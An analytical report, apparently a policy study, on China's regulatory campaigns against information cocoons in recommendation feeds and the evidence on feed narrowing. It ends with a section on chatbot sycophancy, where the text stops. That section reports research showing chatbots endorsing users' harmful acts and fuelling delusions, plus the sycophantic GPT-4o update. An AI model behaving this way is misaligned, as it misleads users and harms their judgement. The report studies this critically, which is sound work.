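The campaign that began in November 2024 was the first to name cocoons as a target, and it put more direct pressure on companies. More than 100 platform executives received legal training in late December, according to Sixth Tone's *Positive Spin*. On 19 January 2025 the CAC started a separate month-long campaign for the Spring Festival, which Cai notes included a call for more inspections of recommendation functions.

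Companies began announcing changes before the campaign ended. Douyin promised ten measures on transparency in January, Huanqiu reported. Kuaishou introduced tools for customising recommendations and opting out of tracking, and promised a billion yuan in cash incentives to promote trustworthy, "positive" content. Kuaishou had a particular reason to please the authorities, because the police had penalised it in November for failings that included a poor "minors' mode".

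Dou describes the features that the CAC singled out in May. Douyin's content-preference review shows users what they have recently watched and lets them adjust their preferences. Xiaohongshu, a social and shopping app, built a similar tool and added an "Explore More" button that is meant to take people out of their usual content with one tap. The CAC also credited Weibo, the messaging app WeChat, Kuaishou and the video site Bilibili, in much vaguer terms, with improving choice, variety and transparency.

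Executives had given more detail at a forum that a CAC bureau organised in Nanning on 30 March. Guangming Online's *今天,我们需要什么样的互联网算法* (2025) ("What kind of internet algorithms do we need today?") reports their speeches. Chen Yong, a vice-president of WeChat's owner Tencent, listed an easier off switch, a "not interested" button, an overall assessment of how varied a user's content is, and categories that users can set. Kuaishou had published its rules for ranking trending searches and had used videos and an automated customer service agent to explain its algorithms.

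Douyin's president, Han Shangyou, said users soon tire of a feed with only one kind of content, so the app's model now ranks videos by more than 100 targets and responds faster to what people search for. Using several targets can make a feed more varied because a news video that few people finish may still do well on another measure, such as how often viewers share it. But if every target is a sign of interest, cooking videos may still score highest on nearly all of them for someone who likes cooking.

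In *平台算法从"黑箱"走向透明* (2025) ("Platform algorithms move from 'black box' to transparency"), Douyin engineer Liu Chang told Wang Xiaowei of the *Securities Times* that the platform limits how often similar items appear, retrieves candidates for several of a user's interests at once, and supports niche subjects. These techniques could matter more than any button, since they also affect people who never open the settings. But they are harder to credit to the campaign, because Liu said that Douyin had always tried to vary its recommendations, and Han's remark about bored users suggests a commercial reason for doing so.

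The most precise results reported at the Nanning forum concerned official messages. Weibo's chief executive, Wang Gaofei, said that Chinese news organisations, which work under Party supervision, had supplied 96% of the social and current-affairs topics on the site's trending list in 2024. The number of topics they hosted in the top ten had risen by 90% in the second half of the year. Weibo also gives extra weight to original posts that these organisations label. Weibo could show the regulator that approved news was reaching a wide public, but none of the executives gave a figure for how varied an individual user's feed was. At the end of the forum, company representatives signed a declaration that algorithms should be a force for good.

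The campaign's other main result was published explanations of how algorithms work. Douyin's transparency site had more than two million visits in less than a year, which is respectable for a technical website but small for an app with hundreds of millions of users. The company also held over 30 meetings about its algorithm with journalists and academics. In August 2025 Beijing's internet regulator extended the practice to other companies. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that the regulator had ordered platforms to publish the rationale, objectives and workings of their algorithms, and that the first batch included Baidu, Weibo and the ride-hailing company Didi, along with Douyin and Kuaishou.

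Wang found that critics regarded some of these disclosures as disguised publicity, because the companies described their improvements without disclosing the core rules, or declared their algorithms ethical without third-party evidence. An investment manager whom Wang interviewed doubted how far the improvements could go. The manager argued that platforms can fairly easily stop rumours or abolish fines for late deliveries, but that information cocoons may come from the business model itself. A platform that earns money from attention will be reluctant to make a feed so varied that people lose interest.

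### The CAC's own verdict

On 22 May 2025 the CAC said in a statement on the campaign's results that the platforms had made progress. An official added that the use of the new features was having no marked effect, that recommended content was not good enough, and that both fell short of what the public expected. This criticism deserves more weight than the praise, because an agency has every reason to present its own campaign as a success. The official gave no figures, so it is unclear whether few people used the features or many used them and saw little change. The complaint about quality also differs from a complaint about narrowness, because a feed can be limited to one subject even if everything in it is excellent.

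Three days later the state broadcaster interviewed people who still felt trapped. Guan Tongyu, a university teacher, said the feed became narrower with use and was hard to escape. A woman named Ma worried about her father, who watches mostly health videos and rarely looks for anything else. She thought older people were more at risk because they know less about how apps work. An expert on the programme advised viewers to turn off personalisation, edit their interest tags and try the new assessment tools. Ma's father might benefit from all of these, although he is among the people least likely to find them.

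The CAC responded to its own criticism by saying that governing algorithms is a long-term and systematic task. The official promised regular inspections and more pressure on platforms to improve content and give users better tools. This response is reasonable, since three months is a short time to redesign a large recommendation system, and people's habits change slowly. But the CAC has published no baseline against which to measure progress.

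### Trending lists, prices and delivery riders

In September 2025 the CAC punished several large platforms. *Platforms punished for lack of oversight* (Luo and Li, 2025) reports that Beijing's regulator, acting under the CAC's guidance, warned Weibo and Kuaishou for letting celebrity gossip and trivia fill their trending lists. The regulator also set them a deadline for corrections and held the responsible staff to account. According to Caixin Global (2025), the series of cases that month also included Xiaohongshu, the news app Toutiao and Alibaba's UC Browser. Marketing-Interactive reported that Kuaishou set up a special team to correct its list and that Weibo promised to strengthen its list's "value orientation".

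Most users see the same trending list, so these cases have little to do with personal cocoons. A trending list is also far easier to police than a personal feed, because anyone can take a screenshot of the celebrity gossip on it. None of the penalties reported in these rounds was for an information cocoon, and no fine for one is publicly known from any other round.

The political leadership continued to call for steadier enforcement. CSIS's *Xi Jinping stressed the need to improve long-term mechanisms for cyberspace governance* records that Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, on 28 November 2025 that cyberspace governance needed better long-term mechanisms. The next large drive on algorithms, however, dealt with a different set of companies. On 3 February 2026 the CAC called in food-delivery, ride-hailing and other platforms and demanded that they start a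 trial of a "negative list" of things their algorithms must not do, according to Trivium China's *CAC unveils algorithm negative list for life services platforms* (2026).

In early May the CAC announced the first results. Fourteen platforms had carried out 63 optimisation measures and made 139 commitments, TechNode reported. The travel site Qunar promised to make prices clearer and stop charging loyal customers more. Meituan, the largest food-delivery company, promised to explain how it assigns orders, improve its overtime rules and protect its riders better. MLex's *Meituan, Didi, Alibaba platforms revamp algorithms under CAC campaign* (2026) lists protecting gig workers as a main aim, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published results from implementing negative list of algorithms* (2026) classes the campaign as competition policy. Of these examples, Qunar's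 promise to improve how it obtains consent for personalised recommendations comes closest to addressing cocoons. The 63 measures may well help riders and customers, but they are not evidence of action against narrow feeds.

### Who uses the off switch, and what it does

Users have had a binding right to turn personalisation off since March 2022, but neither the CAC nor the large platforms appear to have published the share who do so. There are also no public figures for Douyin's preference review or Xiaohongshu's button. Low use would be unsurprising. Xu Ke and Cheng Hua (2022) present a large survey in *算法悖论与制度因应* ("The algorithm paradox and institutional responses") in which Chinese users were very concerned about the risks of algorithms but often acted against that concern. The users also valued the convenience of recommendations.

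Researchers at Peking University designed a trial that could help explain this. *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin's Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* (Gao, Lyu and Meng, 2025) describes a plan to recruit 1,200 Douyin users and divide them at random into three equal groups. One group would read that turning off personalisation helps against overuse, and a week later that it broadens their sources of information. The second would read the same messages in the opposite order, and the third would read something irrelevant. Participants would send screenshots to verify their settings and receive a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial ended. The researchers would also ask why some people switch the algorithm back on. The registration, from May 2025, contains no results.

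In an earlier experiment, in 2022, a team paid some Douyin users to go without personalisation for four weeks and others to stop using the app altogether. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports that the first group used Douyin significantly less afterwards than a control group did, and felt that they worked or studied more efficiently. People who had stopped completely went back to their old level of use, and their mental health was worse. Neither group's opinions became more or less polarised.

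These findings support the off switch more as a remedy for overuse than for cocoons. Four weeks may be too short to change anyone's opinions, and polarisation is only one possible effect of a narrow feed. According to the study's registration, *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022), participants logged out of their accounts so that the algorithm could not draw on their history, rather than using the off switch. Someone who uses the switch stays logged in and may get a different feed. Because participants were paid, the experiment also cannot show how many people would make the change without payment or keep to it.

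Evidence on the other tools is weaker. Qu Runze and Xu Jinghong (2026), in *解构"信息茧房"* ("Deconstructing the 'information cocoon'"), found that people who consider an algorithm transparent report weaker cocoons, partly because they look for information more actively. This suggests the published explanations may help, but the study measures perceived transparency, and people who trust a platform may simply judge its feed more kindly. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) reports complaints from users of TikTok, Douyin's foreign sister app, that unwanted videos keep coming back after they press the "not interested" button. It is unknown whether Douyin's button works better. An independent audit could test this, but there seems to be no public audit of a Chinese feed before and after the 2024–25 campaign.

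### Why campaigns produce buttons

The CAC's campaigns on algorithms follow much the same course each time:

1. The CAC publishes a list of problems and a deadline.
2. Companies inspect themselves and correct what they find.
3. Officials check some of the companies, summon those that have done too little, and set further deadlines.
4. Companies announce improvements and make public commitments.
5. The CAC reports the results and moves on to other problems, or promises regular inspections.

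This method is fast. Within six months of the November 2024 notice, all the major feeds had new controls or explanations, and the CAC had not needed to pass a new law or win a court case. It also reaches competing companies at the same time, so none loses users by changing its feed first. And because officials can ask for more than the law requires, they could press for varied feeds even though the Provisions' article on variety is voluntary.

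The same features explain the results. A company with three months to satisfy an inspector will choose something it can finish and demonstrate in that time, such as a new button. To show that feeds have become more varied, the company would have to choose a measure, record a baseline, and wait for users' behaviour to settle after the changes. It might then have to report that nothing had improved. The CAC has a similar incentive, since it too must announce results at the end, and 63 measures and 139 commitments are easy to count.

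Counting features can greatly exaggerate their effect. Suppose one user in fifty presses "Explore More" and the variety of those users' feeds doubles. The platform can truthfully call the button a success for the people who use it, but if all feeds were equally varied at first, average variety across the platform has risen by only 2%.

A well-meant feature can have the opposite of its intended effect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment on a large, unnamed short-video platform. To encourage sleep, the platform gave a higher ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. to short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed, but only for a randomly chosen group of users. That group's late-night use rose by 14.75% compared with the control group, and its total use rose by 2.18%. Many of these users liked celebrity videos more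 than the algorithm had predicted. It adjusted to their reactions and kept recommending related content, so the increase lasted for weeks after the reminders stopped.

Chen Yong mentioned night-time rest reminders at the Nanning forum as one of Tencent's measures to protect users. Tencent's version may work quite differently, and it may get people to go to bed. An inspector who only confirms that the reminder exists would not learn whether it does. The experiment is more hopeful for cocoons, because it suggests that a week of unfamiliar content can change a feed for much longer if the user responds to it. A platform could test this by showing a random group of users more subjects by default and comparing their feeds with other users' feeds a month later. The large platforms run such experiments all the time, and the CAC could require them to publish the results.

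Requiring independent audits would not be enough by itself. The European Union already makes the largest platforms commission them, and *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines how the auditors tested the controls over recommendations. EY, which audited YouTube, compared recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings had an effect. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although the two services differ in their users and in how people use them. The audits also neglected whether people understand the controls or notice any change after using them. Even so, the YouTube comparison answers whether an outsider can confirm that the controls do anything, a question the Chinese campaigns have left open.

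## Do recommendation algorithms in fact narrow what people see?

The Chinese campaigns were based on the assumption that recommendation algorithms narrow people's feeds. Viewing records from Kuaishou suggest that feeds there narrow after the first two months, but a study of TikTok found no such trend. Users' own choices explain some of the narrowing. Evidence that narrow feeds change people's beliefs is weaker. Experiments lasting from minutes to weeks have mostly found little or no effect. The clearest exception, an experiment on X (formerly Twitter), involved an algorithm that favoured one political side, which is a different problem from a lack of variety.

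### The case against the filter bubble

Bruns thinks the evidence for filter bubbles and echo chambers is so poor that researchers should stop using both terms. He starts with search engines, the subject of Pariser's "BP" anecdote. Researchers in several countries tried to reproduce it on a larger scale, using human searchers, artificial profiles and search results donated by volunteers, and found hardly any differences between users' results. In the United States, Google News kept sending its users to the same five mainstream outlets. Bruns argues that if search engines have a problem, it is that they show everyone too much of the same thing. Such results may still be narrow for each reader, but they cannot split a society into groups that see different facts.

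Bruns argues that most social media users are connected to relatives, colleagues and old classmates, whom they did not choose for their politics. In a 2016 survey he cites, only 23% of American Facebook users said that most people in their network shared their political beliefs. More than a quarter of social media users had blocked or unfriended someone over political posts, which suggests that the platforms had not shielded them from disagreement. Before the German election of 2017, followers of most parties' Facebook pages still met on pages about sport, news and entertainment. Followers of the far-right AfD were the exception, as they concentrated on posts against migrants.

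Social media may even broaden what people read. Fletcher and Nielsen (2018), whose survey research Bruns quotes, found that people who came across news there by accident used more online news sources than people who did not use social media. For example, a woman who opens Facebook to see her cousin's wedding photos may find a link to a newspaper she would never have visited. The comparison does not prove that social media caused the difference, because people who join social networks may have been more curious to begin with.

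The filter bubble also requires people to avoid views they disagree with, and there is little evidence that they do. Liu Qiang and Zhao Xi reviewed foreign research and found that people seek out views they agree with more strongly than they avoid views they disagree with. People who visit more websites that support their opinions also tend to visit more websites that challenge those opinions. Strong partisans often read their opponents to argue with them. Bruns mentions visitors to a white supremacist site who also frequently read the *New York Times*.

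This is a good case against the idea that feeds confine people to political camps, but it applies less to Douyin or Kuaishou. Those apps take most of their videos from strangers, so having a varied circle of friends does little to widen the feed. A person can also know what the other side thinks and still get a feed filled mostly with one topic, such as cooking.

### What Chinese users report about their own feeds

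In 2022 a research centre for positive psychology at Tsinghua University published a report on whether algorithms break cocoons or build them. According to Huanqiu, the researchers surveyed users of Douyin, Kuaishou, Bilibili, Xiaohongshu and WeChat's video service. The longer people used an app, the less likely they were to find its content repetitive. The researchers concluded that recommendation algorithms had not caused cocoons and might, over time, give people a more varied view of the world.

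The survey measured what people noticed, and people who dislike a feed tend to leave it. Suppose 100 people join an app, 40 of them find it repetitive, and 30 of those 40 quit within a year. Only 10 of the remaining 70 users, or 14%, will then call it repetitive, although nobody's feed has changed. Long-term users may also have got used to a narrow feed.

The report also treats use of personalisation as a sign of approval. More than 90% of the short-video users surveyed had it switched on, and on Douyin the figure was above 94%. These figures are only a rough guide to how many users have it on, which the platforms have not published. But personalisation is on by default, so many people will have left it on without ever thinking about it.

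Huanqiu's account of the report gives no sample size and names no funder. It praises Douyin for deliberately showing people subjects they rarely watch. This praise is not evidence that Douyin paid for the work, but readers should not give the report much weight without knowing who funded it and how many people answered.

Other scholars presented their own studies at the report's launch. Yang Guang of Shenzhen University surveyed Toutiao users and found that recommendations widened the range of news they saw, much as Fletcher and Nielsen found for social media. Zheng Wen of Fudan University found more mixed results. WeChat, where people mostly hear from acquaintances, tended to create cocoons, while Weibo, where strangers discuss public affairs, tended to break them, and short-video apps did neither. Zheng's findings support the view that algorithms are not the main cause of cocoons, but they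 do not show that short-video recommendations widen what people see.

By contrast, the survey by Qu and Xu found that people who thought their apps were highly personalised also reported stronger cocoons. The survey, conducted in August 2024, covered 509 users of apps with recommended content, 45% of whom spent more than five hours a day on such apps. The correlation was 0.35, so differences in perceived personalisation account for about 12% of the differences in reported cocoons. A habit of looking for information that supports one's beliefs had a stronger correlation with reported cocoons, at 0.44.

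Some of the link may come from the wording of the questions. Qu and Xu measured personalisation by asking whether recommended content fits the respondent's interests very well, and measured cocoons by asking, among other things, whether the content people encounter usually matches their interests and views. Anyone who agrees with one statement will probably agree with the other, even if their feed covers thirty subjects. Statistical checks did show that the answers formed separate scales, but Qu and Xu warn that answers collected at a single time cannot establish cause and effect.

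### What viewing records show

Records of what people watched avoid these problems. The largest Chinese study of this kind, *An Exploratory Study of Information Cocoon on Short-form Video Platform* (Li, Gao et al., 2022), followed 569,975 people from the day they joined Kuaishou, 1 January 2021, to the end of that year. Three of the researchers worked for Kuaishou. The platform sorts its videos into 820 categories at three levels, so that a clip of a panda belongs to "animals", "wild animals" and "panda".

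The researchers measured variety in two ways. Coverage is the number of categories a person meets. Entropy also takes into account how evenly the videos are spread among them:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of videos in category i. Someone who watches equal amounts of cooking and news has a coverage of 2 and an entropy of 0.69, using natural logarithms. Someone who watches 90% cooking and 10% news has the same coverage but an entropy of only 0.33.

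Variety rose for about two months while new users explored, then fell. The fall was clearest in coverage, while entropy stayed stable among extremely active users. At every stage, users narrowed their feeds further through their own choices, since the videos they watched at least half of were less varied than those the app offered them.

Whether the algorithm started the process is less clear. If accurate predictions caused cocoons, people who watched a large share of what Kuaishou offered them should have had the least varied viewing. But the correlation between the share they watched and the variety of their viewing was −0.05, close to zero. People who followed a wider range of creators watched a somewhat wider range of videos, though that correlation was also weak, at 0.17.

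For these comparisons, the researchers divided each person's entropy by the highest value possible for the number of categories that person had watched. This keeps heavy users from appearing to have more varied tastes merely because they watch more, but it can hide a narrow range of subjects. Someone who watches only cooking and news, in equal amounts, gets a perfect score of 1, while someone who spends half his time on cooking and divides the rest equally among nine other subjects gets 0.78. Accurate predictions on Kuaishou were not associated with lopsided viewing, but they may still have been associated with fewer subjects.

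*Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found a different pattern on TikTok. It used an AI model to describe the videos in people's watch histories, then grouped similar videos into clusters. The share of time that people spent on their favourite clusters stayed almost exactly flat. The median user spent 21% of their time on their top five clusters. Viewing was much more concentrated on a given day than over six months, because people's favourites changed. For example, a person might watch little but football one week and little but home repairs the next.

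*A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) reports a third result, from a week of records on another short-video platform. It compares the number of categories each user saw with the median. People who watched at least three videos a day showed little change, while those who watched fewer fell steadily further into a "bubble". But someone who watches two videos a day can see at most 14 categories in a week, however varied the feed is. A comparison with the median would also miss a general decline, because if every user's feed lost half its categories, the median would halve too.

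The sharpest narrowing appeared in an audit with simulated users. In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded how two real people used short-video apps, interviewed them with an automated system, and trained AI agents to imitate them. They then ran the agents on new Bilibili accounts. After 800 interactions, the number of categories in any 50 consecutive videos had fallen by 20% for one agent and 40% for the other.

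The researchers also tested how hard it is to get out of an information cocoon, using accounts that had already adapted to each agent. After 400 interactions, they reversed the agent's behaviour, so that it lingered on videos it would have skipped and skipped those it would have watched. They then compared the mix of videos before and after, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Bilibili scored 0.34 and 0.27 for the two agents, Kuaishou 0.27 and 0.24, and Douyin 0.29 and 0.11. On Bilibili, comedy fell from 17.5% of one agent's feed to about 6%, and music replaced much of it.

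Zhao and colleagues interpret a low score as a bubble that is hard to escape. But a feed with no personalisation would also score close to 0. The agents also imitated the two people only roughly. One person watched a video for 7.8 seconds on average, and the agent's predictions for that person were off by an average of 5.1 seconds. The method is promising because outsiders can use it without a platform's permission, but two imitated users cannot represent hundreds of millions.

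None of these studies could compare users with similar people who had no personalised feed, and people's tastes settle even without an algorithm. Liu Qiang and Zhao Xi describe a study of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, where both the films offered to users and the films they rated became less varied over time. But the range narrowed more slowly for users who followed the recommendations than for those who ignored them. A decline like the one on Kuaishou therefore does not prove that the algorithm made the narrowing worse.

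A study of YouTube came closer to making the missing comparison. Researchers gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people and had them follow the recommendations, whatever they were. Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of the study, concluded that a person who did this would probably see less radical content than they normally do (Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*). When an account with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations soon became moderate too. The study concerns political extremes, so it doesn't show whether YouTube narrows the range of subjects people see.

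### How a feedback loop could create a cocoon

In a 2023 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Piao and colleagues proposed an explanation of how information cocoons form, which Tsinghua University summarises in *How do we get stuck in dead ends on online information platforms?* The researchers analysed more than 500 million records from a video service and Microsoft News, then built a model using methods from statistical physics, which describes how large numbers of small interactions produce a stable overall state. In the model, a person's information can be diverse, partly cocooned or deeply cocooned.

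In the feedback loop described earlier, matching by similarity and positive reactions push people towards a cocoon, while negative reactions and random exploration push them away from it. Whether people end up in a cocoon depends on which pair is stronger.

A simplified example shows how the same system can end in any of the three states. Suppose a feed contains only cooking and news, and each subject's share tomorrow is proportional to the square of its share today, which slightly amplifies any lead. A feed that starts at 55% cooking moves to 60%, 69%, 83% and 96%, and soon shows nothing else. If the platform instead fills a fifth of the feed at random, half with cooking and half with news, cooking levels off at about 89%. If it fills three-fifths at random, the feed drifts back to an even split. In this example, a small lead for cooking grows if less than half of the feed is random and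 shrinks otherwise.

The model shows how a cocoon can form without anyone intending it, and why a little variety may not be enough. We cannot tell from it which state Douyin is in, because that depends on how much exploration Douyin's feed contains. Yong Li, who led the research, says that most users have no idea when they are in a cocoon and that government regulation is urgently needed. If most users are indeed unaware, that is another reason to distrust surveys of perceived cocoons. The need for regulation does not follow from the model, since a platform could add more exploration without any law.

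The research also suggests that people who want to escape a cocoon should press "not interested" on some of the content they would normally like. The woman in the earlier example would have to press it on cooking videos rather than on the news.

### Do narrow feeds change what people believe?

Even if a feed becomes narrow, its users may keep the opinions they had. The best-known recent test is a set of experiments that Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. An earlier version, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, sets out the method:

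1. Participants answered questions about their politics, including their views on gun control or the minimum wage.
2. A week later they visited a website that looked like YouTube and were given a video on one of these subjects.
3. They could watch or skip it, and then chose the next video from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos.
4. The researchers had taken the recommendations from YouTube itself and changed the mix. Some people got mostly videos from the same side as the last one they had watched, and others got an equal number from each side.
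5. Everyone answered the political questions again.

The early version of the paper covered three experiments with 7,851 people, and the published version covers four with nearly 9,000. One-sided recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed on the site, but barely affected their opinions.

This is strong evidence about a single session. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and most Americans had been hearing arguments about gun control for years. The researchers say that they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on especially susceptible people, and that an academic experiment of feasible size may miss small effects. Meta, the owner of Facebook, gave them a grant with no conditions attached, and they also received money from universities and the US National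 Science Foundation.

In longer experiments during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta had replaced some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds with posts in chronological order. These users saw noticeably different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change either.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that such experiments began too late, because switching off an algorithm may not undo the influence it has already had. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. The researchers did not need the company's help because X offered both feeds. A total of 4,965 people completed the study.

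Turning on the algorithm changed people's opinions. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, than those who kept the chronological feed. They were also 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Turning off the algorithm had no comparable effect on people who were already using it.

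The researchers found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts from traditional media. It led some users to follow conservative activists, and those users kept following the activists after returning to the chronological feed.

The effects were modest, and they came from about 1,200 people who had originally avoided the default feed and may be unusual in other ways. Neither switch changed people's party loyalty or how much they disliked the other party. Still, the experiment weakens the argument that algorithms must be harmless because removing them has no effect.

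The algorithm on X changed which side people heard more from, but it may have covered as many subjects as before, so the study by Gauthier and colleagues does not show that narrow feeds change beliefs. They also cite an independent experiment in which moving hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down in people's feeds on X changed how people felt about the other party. Bruns thinks the rise in abuse between political opponents deserves more attention than any lack of contact between them. *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test* (2025) similarly notes that platforms may increase polarisation even though most do not create uniform environments of opinion.

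There is much less evidence from China. In the 2022 experiment described earlier, four weeks without personalisation did not change how polarised Douyin users' opinions were. That finding is less reassuring in light of the results from X, because the participants had already been using the personalised feed.

### Why the findings disagree

Studies of whether feeds narrow often measure different things. The Kuaishou team counted subjects, while the YouTube experiments varied political viewpoints, and a feed can be narrow in one respect and broad in the other. Few Chinese studies measure viewpoints. One that does, Liu Heqing's *观念流* ("Flows of ideas", 2024), tracked the emotions, collective outlooks and prejudices in what a platform showed its users. These rose and fell with outside events, roughly in step across users, and the differences between users did not keep growing. This is hard to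 reconcile with the idea that each user is drifting into a separate information cocoon.

Studies of political viewpoints also use different measures. Tech Policy Press' *From Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Rabbit Holes to Feedback Loops* lists several. One team calculated how far people's opinions differ from those of their contacts in a simulated network. Another measured the share of time people spend on news sites from the opposing side. A third estimated the average political slant of the videos that YouTube recommends. A person could score badly on one of these measures and well on the other two.

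How narrow someone's viewing appears also depends on the categories and the period used to measure it. Suppose half of a man's videos are about football and half about basketball. He probably has one interest under Kuaishou's 36 broadest categories, but at least two under its 483 finest. The period can matter even more. If he watches the same amount each day, but only football on Monday, only cooking on Tuesday and a different subject on each of the next three days, each day looks like a cocoon, although no subject takes up more than a fifth of his viewing over the five days.

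Outsiders also lack good data. A platform's own records are the most complete, but researchers usually need the company's cooperation to use them. Readers may therefore wonder which results the company would have allowed them to publish, although the Kuaishou team did report narrowing. Donated histories come from volunteers, and simulated accounts only approximate real people. Almost all of these studies cover a single app, but a woman whose Douyin feed is all cooking may read three newspapers on WeChat. Liu Qiang and Zhao Xi point out that surveys can cover all of a person's sources, but that people don't remember well whether they have encountered opposing ideas.

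*碎片化如何塑造内容多样性* ("How fragmentation shapes content diversity"), a study of 337 Bilibili users by Li Hua, Wang Qifang and Min Yong (2025), responds to the conflicting results by calling for several methods of assessment. *Understanding the Information Cocoon* (2025) instead offers what it calls the first unified set of measures for cocoons in news recommendation, covering topic variety and group polarisation. It appeared three years after the Recommendation Provisions took effect and several months after the 2024–25 campaign ended.

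Even with a perfect measure of variety, researchers would not know how little is too little. They can report that coverage fell by 20%, but whether this is a cocoon depends on what the person has lost. Nobody has shown that people become worse informed or less tolerant when the entropy of what they see falls below a certain level, so any threshold would be a political decision.

### What a regulator could justify

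The evidence gives regulators good reason to require platforms to measure how varied individual feeds are and publish the results. Much of the disagreement exists because only the platforms have the necessary data, and the requirement would cost them little. It would be justified even if the results were reassuring.

The case for giving users control over their feeds does not depend on this evidence, because people may reasonably want to decide how a company uses records of their behaviour even if their feeds are varied. But a regulator should not expect too much from letting users turn the algorithm off. On X, the accounts that people had followed because of the algorithm continued to influence what they saw after they turned it off. The effect might fade faster on Douyin, which depends less on followed accounts, but no published experiment has tested this.

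The case for requiring some unfamiliar content by default is weaker but still reasonable. Piao and colleagues' model supports showing people more unfamiliar content but does not support a particular amount, and people may skip whatever the platform adds. A fixed quota would be hard to defend. A fine based only on a decline in variety would also be hard to defend, because the same decline might have occurred without personalisation.

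There is little evidence to support special rules against cocoons for groups thought to be vulnerable. On Kuaishou, users' sex, age, type of city and phone price together explained only about 1% of the differences in how evenly they spread their viewing. Children's viewing was slightly more lopsided than that of other users. There was no sign that older people were especially at risk, although the woman interviewed by the state broadcaster had feared this for her father. Children may still need protection from overuse or harmful videos, but a regulator should defend rules for them on those grounds.

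The weakest justification for the rules is that cocoons are dividing society or changing people's politics. The experiments give a regulator no evidence for this, though they do not rule it out over many years. The results from X would better support requiring platforms to disclose which sources and political views their algorithms promote. Such a requirement would be awkward for the CAC because it requires platforms to promote approved content.

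A regulator could test whether algorithms cause the narrowing by extending the randomised trials suggested earlier to new users and giving some of them a less personalised feed. The trial would have to run well beyond two months, the point at which the decline on Kuaishou began.

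## What do sycophantic models do to the people who use them?

Leading chatbots take the user's side far more often than human advisers do, and stored memories of the user often make a model more sycophantic. In experiments, people who had one conversation with a chatbot that agreed with them were surer that they were right, and less willing to apologise, than people whose chatbot had disagreed. Whether an ordinary chatbot does harm compared with no chatbot is less clear. In the broadest experiment, advice from a moderately sycophantic chatbot made people's decisions less extreme, and more accurate where there was a right answer. The experiments have lasted weeks at most, so the effects of years of agreement are unknown.

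### How often chatbots take the user's side

Since the 2023 work by Sharma and colleagues, researchers have increasingly measured sycophancy with personal questions that have no correct answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models this way, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. The *Science* version of their study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Another AI model judged whether each answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

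Human advisers endorsed the user's conduct in 39% of the advice cases. The paper gives the models' average as 48% higher, which seems to mean 48 percentage points, or a rate of about 87%, because its chart shows differences from the human figure. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts, although the researchers had picked only posts where the forum had condemned the writer. They sided with the user in 47% of the cases involving harmful acts.

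These rates leave out answers that took no explicit side. The typical model took a side on only 885 of the advice requests and 1,432 of the harmful statements, so it openly endorsed roughly one in ten of all the harmful statements it received. That is still a lot, though far less than half. But Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral reply as approval, so counting open endorsements may miss some of the encouragement users perceive.

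Some of the models in this test, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, date from 2024. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found no sign that newer models were becoming more sycophantic. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning, and they measured what share of the arguments in the reply supported that leaning.

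There is little evidence on Chinese models. Neither study covered ByteDance's popular chatbot Doubao or Kimi, from the start-up Moonshot, so regulators would have to test them to learn how sycophantic they are. Cheng and colleagues worked in English and compared the models' responses with judgments from an English-language forum. Models might agree more or less readily in Chinese, and Chinese users might distinguish tact from flattery differently.

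Developers can also examine real conversations. In 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of how people ask Claude for personal guidance. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the analysis found sycophancy was most common in relationship advice, and that users could push the model towards validating them. Such analysis is useful because outsiders have no access to these records, but this also means they cannot check the figures.

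The most extreme examples come from people who developed delusions while talking to a chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the chat logs of such users and finds that the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of its messages, for example by comparing an idea to intellectual property worth billions. These logs show how bad sycophancy can get, but not how often it gets that bad, because the researchers studied people who had already come to harm.

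### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a model becoming more sycophantic began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model praising absurd business ideas and congratulating a person who claimed to have stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and returned to an earlier version.

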